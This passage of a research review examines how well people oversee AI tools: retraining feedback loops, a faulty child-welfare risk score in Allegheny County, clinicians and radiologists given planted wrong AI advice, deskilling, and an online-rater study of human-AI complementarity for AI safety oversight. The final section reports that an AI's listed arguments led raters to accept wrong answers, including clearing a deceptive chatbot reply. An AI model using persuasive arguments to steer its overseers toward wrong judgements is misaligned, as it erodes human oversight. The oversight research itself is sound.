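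Developers can also leave out of the training data patients whose outcomes the model may have changed. Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best in both studies by Adam and colleagues, and the Toronto team found that a similar rule may help. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping these patients did not fully restore performance. Unless the hospital has recorded which predictions staff acted on, this approach also removes many of the sickest patients, from whom the model has the most to learn.

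*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes keeping such records by tagging each AI-influenced entry with the model version and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. Automatic retraining would pause when tagged entries exceed a set share of the training data, and the paper suggests starting with 15%. But an overall share could hide the problem. If the hospital treated 20,000 patients that year, the 1,000 in the worked example would make up only 5% of the year's data, even though the alert would have influenced every recent case of their kind.

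Some developers now have an AI judge score the training examples, which makes the source of each label matter even more. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of each label and auditing a random sample that includes AI-labelled cases. It proposes testing whether AI labels can replace clinicians' labels by training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and comparing them. None of the clinical studies it reviews had made this comparison prospectively with measures independent of the AI judge.

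Labels can also lose their independence from the model in less obvious ways. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. This is a cheap way to monitor many hospitals, but if the radiologists saw the predictions before writing their reports, the comparison partly measures how much they deferred to the imaging model.

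### Locked versions and change control plans

A hospital can break the loop by locking the model, as draft Annex 22 would require for critical uses in drug manufacturing. The 2020 simulation shows the benefit of leaving a model unchanged, but a locked model becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. It also still influences the records that other models learn from, as the kidney example shows.

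The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something in between for medical devices. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes its intended changes to an AI device in advance and can then make them without a new application for each one. FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 to replace a December 2024 version. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software functions*, a plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) adds that the guidance explains which changes still need a new submission.

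Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and called this a missed opportunity to improve performance, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

A plan protects against drift only if the manufacturer tests each new version against sound labels. Suppose the manufacturer in the worked example tests the third version on the previous year's records, in which 16% of the patients deteriorated. The third version predicts 24%, which is closer to 16% than the first version's 40%, so it scores better even though it has stopped warning about these patients. To prevent this, the manufacturer could commit in its plan to testing every update on patients whose care the alert had not influenced.

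## Child-abuse hotline staff who received faulty risk scores

A technical fault distorted many of the risk scores that staff used at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff therefore received wrong predictions by accident, whereas researchers had chosen how often clinicians received them in the hospital simulations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the staff's decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, but the result is probably still the strongest field evidence that reviewers can catch a model's errors.

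### How the score worked and what went wrong

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether Allegheny County should investigate. The screener hears the caller's account and can look up records on the children and adults involved, including past contact with child services and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of data fields, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense them into one number.

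The tool used one model to estimate the chance that a child would be removed from home and another to estimate the chance that somebody would report the child again. It converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the report carried a "mandatory" flag, and the screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

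The scores were faulty because some live database queries returned zero when they should have returned another value. The model could therefore treat a parent with four earlier reports as having none. The fault lasted until February 2019, and screeners did not know about it (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*).

De-Arteaga and colleagues used model inputs recalculated later from the county's records to recover the correct scores. The method is slightly imprecise because some records had changed since the call, for instance when an investigation identified a different adult as the perpetrator.

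Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the case in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that of 10,946 reports, 53% had a score that was too low, 24% had one that was too high, and 22% had the right one. Most of the errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the mandatory flag did not, and 41 reports carried it wrongly.

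### How often staff departed from wrong scores

The 2020 study left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and families already under investigation, since screeners had no choice about those. That left 11,802 reports. If screeners had simply followed the number on the screen, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right. They did not:

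| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory flag displayed, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory flag displayed by mistake | 57% |

Staff were best at noticing scores that were too low. They investigated reports that deserved a mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported their choices fairly well. In the 11–15 band, more than half of the investigated reports with too low a score led the county to open a case, compared with 15% of the others.

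Staff used the score but still departed from it when it was badly wrong, which is what an organisation wants from a reviewer. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved a flag, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. Below the top band, staff investigated reports with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones. The table implies that staff overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory flags and 34% of all mandatory flags. But there were only about 41 wrong flags, so the 43% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, and the difference could easily be chance.

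The reanalysis by Fogliato and colleagues instead compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Staff investigated the wrongly flagged reports more often, and those investigations led to services less often. This may be a sign of automation bias, though the numbers are again too small to be sure. The result is compatible with the earlier comparison, since staff may have resisted wrong flags somewhat more than right ones and still have investigated some families only because of the flag.

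### What staff knew that the model did not

Unlike the model, the screeners had heard the call. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty score implies a 10% risk when the correct figure is 30%, and the caller is a teacher describing bruises of a kind that is eight times as likely if the child is in danger. By Bayes' rule, this evidence should raise a screener's estimate from 10% to 47%, or from 30% to 77% if the score had been correct. Either result would justify a visit, but a reviewer who had only the faulty score might leave the family alone. Independent evidence can therefore make up for a wrong score even if the reviewer never suspects a fault.

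Screeners could also open the records that the software had misread. When the query had wrongly returned zero earlier reports, the county's system still listed them. This is a different kind of protection because it relies on the same data as the model, so it would fail if the records themselves were wrong. The study cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of protection, and it does not show how often staff checked the records.

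People can also interpret a record in ways that a score does not reflect. One screener quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) searched criminal and medical files only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to the current report.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience might have helped too, since many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Among reports without a mandatory flag, staff investigated more often when the score was too low than when it was correct. The difference was about 14 percentage points for screeners who had worked without the tool, 15 for those who had started after its introduction and 14 for temporary staff. Prior experience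 does not seem to have been essential, although newer staff may have learned from older colleagues. The newer full-time screeners did follow the score slightly more closely, which could matter once no one on staff has worked without it.

Screeners' authority also affected which errors they corrected. They could investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone but needed approval to drop a flagged one, and they corrected errors most readily when they didn't need approval. That may not be the whole explanation, because leaving a child in danger is a worse mistake than an unnecessary visit, and screeners may have been more alert to it. They could get approval, since Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed only 61% of the automatic flags over two years.

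### Why an override is not always a caught error

The corrected score is still only a prediction. If the model displayed a faulty score of 12 instead of 17, a screener who departed from the 12 moved towards the corrected score, but a child with a score of 17 may be perfectly safe. The study also cannot provide a catch rate, because nobody knows which of the families that staff left alone needed a visit. Even the cases that the county opened are an imperfect check, since another official decided to open them, probably using many of the same records.

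The fault was also not random, as Fogliato and colleagues stress. It turned counts into zeros, which changed nothing for families whose counts were already zero. It therefore affected families with a history, many of whom screeners might have investigated anyway. Cheng and Chouldechova's figures fit this explanation. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff investigated those scored too low 27 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. The gap shrank to 12 points after adjustment for the allegations, the family's characteristics, the supervisor and the month. The remaining gap is better evidence that staff corrected for the faulty scores than the contrast between 60% and 30%, though unrecorded differences, such as the caller's tone, could explain part of it.

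The wrong scores still influenced staff. In the same adjusted analysis, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. If the score caused that rise, a score five points too low made an investigation about 6 percentage points less likely. Across thousands of reports, the fault probably left some children without a visit.

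It is more troubling that screeners compensated for the fault in one report after another for two and a half years without realising that the software was broken. Allegheny County (2019) reported a survey in which 72% of call screeners thought a score seemed inaccurate occasionally, and another 11% thought so a moderate amount of the time. But anyone would expect an occasional odd score from an imperfect model, and the display did not include the inputs, so screeners could not see the false zeros. Families could not help find the fault, because they and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center. Finding it required comparing many cases at once, as with the deviation tool at the packaging site, and a routine comparison of the live inputs with the stored records would have revealed it.

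The county still uses the tool but has changed what screeners see. In the version that Allegheny County (2024) describes, the software labels a report "low-risk" and defaults to no investigation if the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven years old. Supervisors can override the default and regularly do. The old fault mostly made scores too low, and screeners corrected those scores without such a default in place. If a similar fault occurred today, screeners might not do as well as they did in 2016 and 2017.

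### Randomised trials of similar tools

The Allegheny studies had to rely on an accident, but *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the software showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. It hid the score for the rest.

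The model relied mainly on a family's history with child services and did not use the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, although state law required an investigation. Workers knew this because their training had included such examples. The allegation was deliberately left for the team to assess, so they always had important information that the model lacked.

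Access to the score seems to have protected children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, though a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant.

Workers seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations towards high scores. They found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated with the tool, compared with 6% without it. Among children with the top score whom they decided not to investigate, the later harm index was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 with it. The teams' notes may explain the improvement, as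 they mentioned custody, siblings and whether something in the family had changed more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the allegation.

The trial could not directly test whether the county would have done better to follow the score alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers had visited, but the algorithm would have skipped, would have been no worse off without the visit. Workers with the score still did slightly better across plausible assumptions about how much a visit helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence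 that people and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that they beat people alone. The estimates also suggest that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

In a newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors kept their discretion. Here the score did shift decisions towards the children with the highest predicted risk, who received more services and foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This suggests that following a score more closely can help when the score is good.

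Both trials measured whether a working score improves human decisions. Neither inserted errors on purpose to test whether people notice a faulty score, which would be hard to justify when the decisions affect real children. A county could run that test with recorded calls from closed cases.

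## Doctors reviewing unreliable AI advice

Several teams have tested doctors by giving them wrong AI advice on recorded or invented cases, and the results are less encouraging than the record of Allegheny's call screeners.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors still in training, and only 11 were experienced.

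The team told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its answers by hand to control how often it was wrong. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the team also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

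Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the fall.

Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. The 58% is therefore also the share of AI errors they caught. This is higher than in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, but random guessing would have caught 50%.

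Participants had the opposite problem in the first block. The AI was right nine times out of ten, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 90%. To score 81%, participants must have wrongly overruled it in at least 9% of cases, and in more if they caught its one mistake. The same thing can happen with harder tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

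Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Participants failed to meet the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three.

### Why the doctors doubted themselves

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the team asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed some. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, but sooner. In the group that answered first, confidence dropped although accuracy did not.

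Participants in one group answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. This was intended as a safeguard, which psychologists call cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this gap could be chance, so the result is stronger evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

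Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice might not help, because it reveals disagreements without showing who is wrong. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will be right in 86% of such disagreements, so a doctor who believes its advertised accuracy has good reason to defer to it.

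Many disagreements together are more informative than one. The same doctor should disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten if it is 96% accurate, and on about eight in ten if it is always wrong. If the AI were still 96% accurate, the chance of eight or more disagreements in ten would be roughly 1 in 5,500. A doctor who concentrates on one recording at a time may not keep count, but software could. Logging the doctor's first answer may therefore be more useful for monitoring the AI than for correcting its individual answers.

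Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, using tools that track changes in how common a diagnosis is and in the patient mix. Such tools could have missed this failure, because the AI called six, seven, six and five recordings abnormal in the four blocks, so its output looked fairly steady while its accuracy fell sharply. Counting disagreements would have made the failure much easier to notice.

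The experiment tested one narrow skill in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. Many participants were trainees, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI failed completely within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might decline over months or only for some patients. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice from one case to the next, but doctors would have more time to learn how their patients fared. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, nobody can tell how much of the final drop they caused.

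### Errors in replies to patients

In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the AI did not break down, and most of its drafted replies were sound. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four planted errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

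On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts, according to PCMed Project. One physician caught all four, and only five flagged the last one. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

Many physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. For each error, at least 65% of physicians missed it and no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% changed something else. A hospital that measured review by counting edits would count these drafts as properly checked.

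The result fits Bainbridge's argument that people monitor a machine poorly when they have only the information it has. The patients were fictitious, so a physician could not remember the child or know how worried the parents usually are. The reply about the stomach bug was also plausible on its own, since vomiting has many harmless causes. To see the problem, the physician had to reread the patient's message and work out the diagnosis independently, although the draft was meant to save that work.

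A missed error of this kind also damages the medical record. Hospitals mostly run these tools in the inbox of the electronic record system, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes, and the reply goes out under the doctor's name. If the child's parents call again the next day, a nurse who opens the record will read that a doctor considered the symptoms and thought the child had a stomach bug. The entry is legible, dated and attributed to the doctor, but the doctor never made that judgement, and the nurse may treat it as a reason not to worry.

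Software can spread the error further. Several studies in the same review stress the value of giving the model context, such as the patient's most recent assessment. If that assessment is wrong, it could affect the next draft and any future model trained on the record.

Physicians may be warier in practice than in the simulation. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent. The pilots mostly tracked measures like message length and how much of the text changed, not how many errors clinicians missed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI drafts with real responses, which a team used to study 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. A tool like this could help a hospital estimate how often the model makes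 errors, but would not by itself measure how often doctors catch them.

Review seems to work much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, review corrected about 88% of the faulty ones, compared with a third in the message simulation. People checking a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said. They also find errors often, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

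### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Wrong advice also affects specialists such as radiologists, who have practised reading mammograms thousands of times. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

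| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have misjudged without the AI.

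A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, includes that comparison. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's public screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports the results, which were published in *Radiology* in July. The readers examined 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed. They found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it, a drop of nearly half.

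Taib and colleagues attribute this to a less thorough search, since readers' eyes rested on the images less often when the AI had missed the cancer. The difference was small, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47, and seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Readers may also have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

False alarms did not have this effect. On the 14 mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, readers were correct 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. Their low accuracy without the AI suggests that images that fool the AI tend to fool people too.

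The Allegheny screeners were best at correcting the kind of error these radiologists missed. The screeners had heard the caller, while the radiologists had only the image that the AI had already analysed. The radiology experiment was also small, used one company's software and contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would see in an ordinary week.

People can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist then reviewed it. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because its threshold produced too many false alarms. Organisations worried about staff deferring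 to AI should therefore also check how much staff defer to each other.

### Better results in a large trial

The strongest evidence for AI-supported reading comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

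In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. Radiologists in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

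The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many dangerous cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. It had 82, compared with 93 in the standard group. The title of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% margin the team had set in advance.

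Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this increase came from about 75 extra cancers found at screening rather than from the drop of 11 in interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

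### How a better team can still miss the AI's errors

The MASAI results are consistent with the experiments in which the AI gave wrong suggestions, because a team's average depends mostly on cases where the AI is right. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI marks 850 of the tumours. Radiologists working alone would find about 75% of those 850 and 70% of the 150 that the AI misses. With the AI, they would find 90% of the tumours it marks but only 40% of those it misses. The 70% and 40% figures are close to what Taib and colleagues observed, and the others are invented.

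| | Found among the 850 the AI marks | Found among the 150 the AI misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 640 | 105 | 745 |
| Radiologists with AI | 765 | 60 | 825 |

The team finds 80 more cancers even though it has become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A hospital that saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect a problem with its reviewers.

The advantage depends on the AI continuing to perform well. In this example, AI support raises the detection rate by about 15 percentage points when the AI marks the tumour and lowers it by 30 when it does not, so it has no net effect if the AI marks two-thirds of tumours. If a software update reduced that share to half, radiologists would find 650 cancers with the AI and about 725 without it. In the heart-sound experiment, participants also became less accurate than they were unaided once the AI was right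 only 60% of the time, and most of them did not notice.

Hall quotes an editorial on the *Radiology* experiment in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. These tests would show whether the AI was approaching the break-even point, even if readers hadn't noticed a change.

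A trial with pathologists shows why AI's average effect on diagnoses should be measured separately from how often doctors catch its errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them. On 93 occasions, a pathologist using the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Without it, the same pathologist had also been wrong in 81 of these cases and right in the other 12. Only those 12 would count as harm done by the AI, but all 93 wrong diagnoses would have entered the patients' records with a specialist's approval.

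The MASAI team has not yet answered this question for breast screening. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said the team was studying how the AI influences radiologists' reading. The team plans to run the same software on the standard group's mammograms and compare how radiologists with and without the AI handled examinations that the software rated low-risk or high-risk. This would show how often radiologists missed cancers in women the AI considered low-risk. England started a larger programme in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

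### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with AI for years may also lose skill at the task, as Bainbridge warned. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to The Decoder, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of those performed before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those performed afterwards.

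The 6-percentage-point fall has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and remained after researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI had partly caused it.

The main objection to the study is that it compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something else may have changed in the meantime. For example, the centres may have used AI for some kinds of patient and not others. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations, and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The doctors also used only one AI system, and they were highly experienced, so the study cannot show what happens to trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

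Even if the loss is real, patients may still be better off with AI. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, although the gain in the first trial was mainly in small adenomas. If doctors' detection rate rises by 9 points with AI and falls by 6 points without it, a centre finds more adenomas as long as it uses AI in more than 40% of examinations. The 40% figure is only a rough guide, because the trials and the Polish study involved different doctors and patients.

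The loss of unaided skill matters for human review even where the AI is always on. Doctors need that skill to find adenomas that the AI has not marked, so if it declined, they would catch fewer of the AI's omissions. The decline would also distort one of the two standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose, that a doctor and AI together should do "no worse than the doctor alone". If doctors alone find fewer adenomas each year, this standard becomes easier to meet, and a hospital that first made the comparison after years of AI use could pass without having improved anything. The hospital would need to record its doctors' performance before it introduces the AI and keep that as the benchmark.

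Experts responding to the Polish study called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI. Schlicker and colleagues think making doctors give their own answer first may also help preserve their skills, although it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

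## Experiments on people checking AI answers and data labels

The experiments that gave doctors wrong advice involved a few dozen people at most, and each covered one kind of case. Researchers can recruit many more online workers. These workers are also relevant because developers pay people like them to check the labels on training data.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and mostly resembled the work of overseeing an AI system. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question without help, three with one form of AI help, and three with another. The team used the most common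 answer in each group of three.

### People and models make different mistakes

Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. Out of every 1,000 questions, both were right on 498, only the groups on 127, only Sonnet on 155, and neither on 220. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore score 78.0%, almost 13 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone.

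Researchers call this human-AI complementarity, meaning that people and AI together can do better than either alone. It depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If people's mistakes were unrelated to Sonnet's, people would have correctly answered about 217 of the 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong. They correctly answered 127, because questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too.

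Even so, people complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the unaided groups, but its mistakes were more like Sonnet's. On the questions set aside for testing, always picking the better of the two models' answers would give a score of 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for always picking the better of Sonnet's and people's. The difference was clear in the robot questions about simple household tasks, where people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

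### AI help removed many of the corrections

The team tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each and without marking a preferred answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But a reviewer can only improve on a model's answers where the model is wrong, and there people were less accurate with help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they had its list. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

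The following table converts the percentages to numbers of right answers per 1,000 questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's list | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

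Gemini's help produced 72 more right answers on questions where an organisation could have used Gemini's answer without asking anybody. But with that help, the organisation would lose 52 of the 132 cases in which people could have corrected Gemini. An organisation that looked only at the last column would see a net gain of 20 right answers and adopt the help.

Sonnet's list sometimes included the right answer even when Sonnet favoured a wrong one, which could have helped people notice mistakes. But when raters chose from such a list, they picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its arguments probably persuaded them to pick wrong answers.

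In one case, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet's list included the argument that the chatbot had told the truth, and two of the three raters who saw this argument accepted it.

Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing open in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were mostly reviewing Gemini's work, as in the arrangements the method was meant to improve on.

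The robot questions most closely resemble a real approval step, and on these, groups with AI help missed more unsafe plans. When a detailed plan was unsafe, unaided groups recognized this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for groups given Sonnet's list and 84.9% for those given Gemini's questions. Groups with help were better at approving safe plans.

AI help was valuable where people lacked knowledge, raising accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's list lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, but this comparison is somewhat unfair to AI help because the version of Sonnet that wrote the list could not search the web.

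### Why these figures are not catch rates

These raters had to supply the right answer, whereas a reviewer can catch an error just by rejecting it. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted several clues. A rater who realized the model had named the wrong director, but then chose another wrong one, would have caught the error and still scored nothing. On questions with many possible answers, the 20.6% and 21.8% could therefore be well below the share of errors the raters caught.

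The unaided raters also had no AI answer to reject, so their 36.7% measures how well they answer hard questions, not how well they review. The raters with help did not always see the mistake in question, because the team compared them with answers the models had given separately, which could differ from what the raters saw. Measuring how well raters answer is the same as measuring how well they review only when the question is yes-or-no and the rater saw the wrong answer.

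The answer keys may also contain mistakes. The team accepted datasets whose keys were at least 90% accurate, so up to 100 answers in 1,000 could be wrong. If Sonnet answered most of those questions correctly, they could make up more than a quarter of its 347 apparent errors, and help that led people to the right answer would count as harm. Shi and colleagues found one such case. Raters seemed to have trusted a false accusation against an AI agent, but when the team read the transcript, they saw that the agent had done what the model described.

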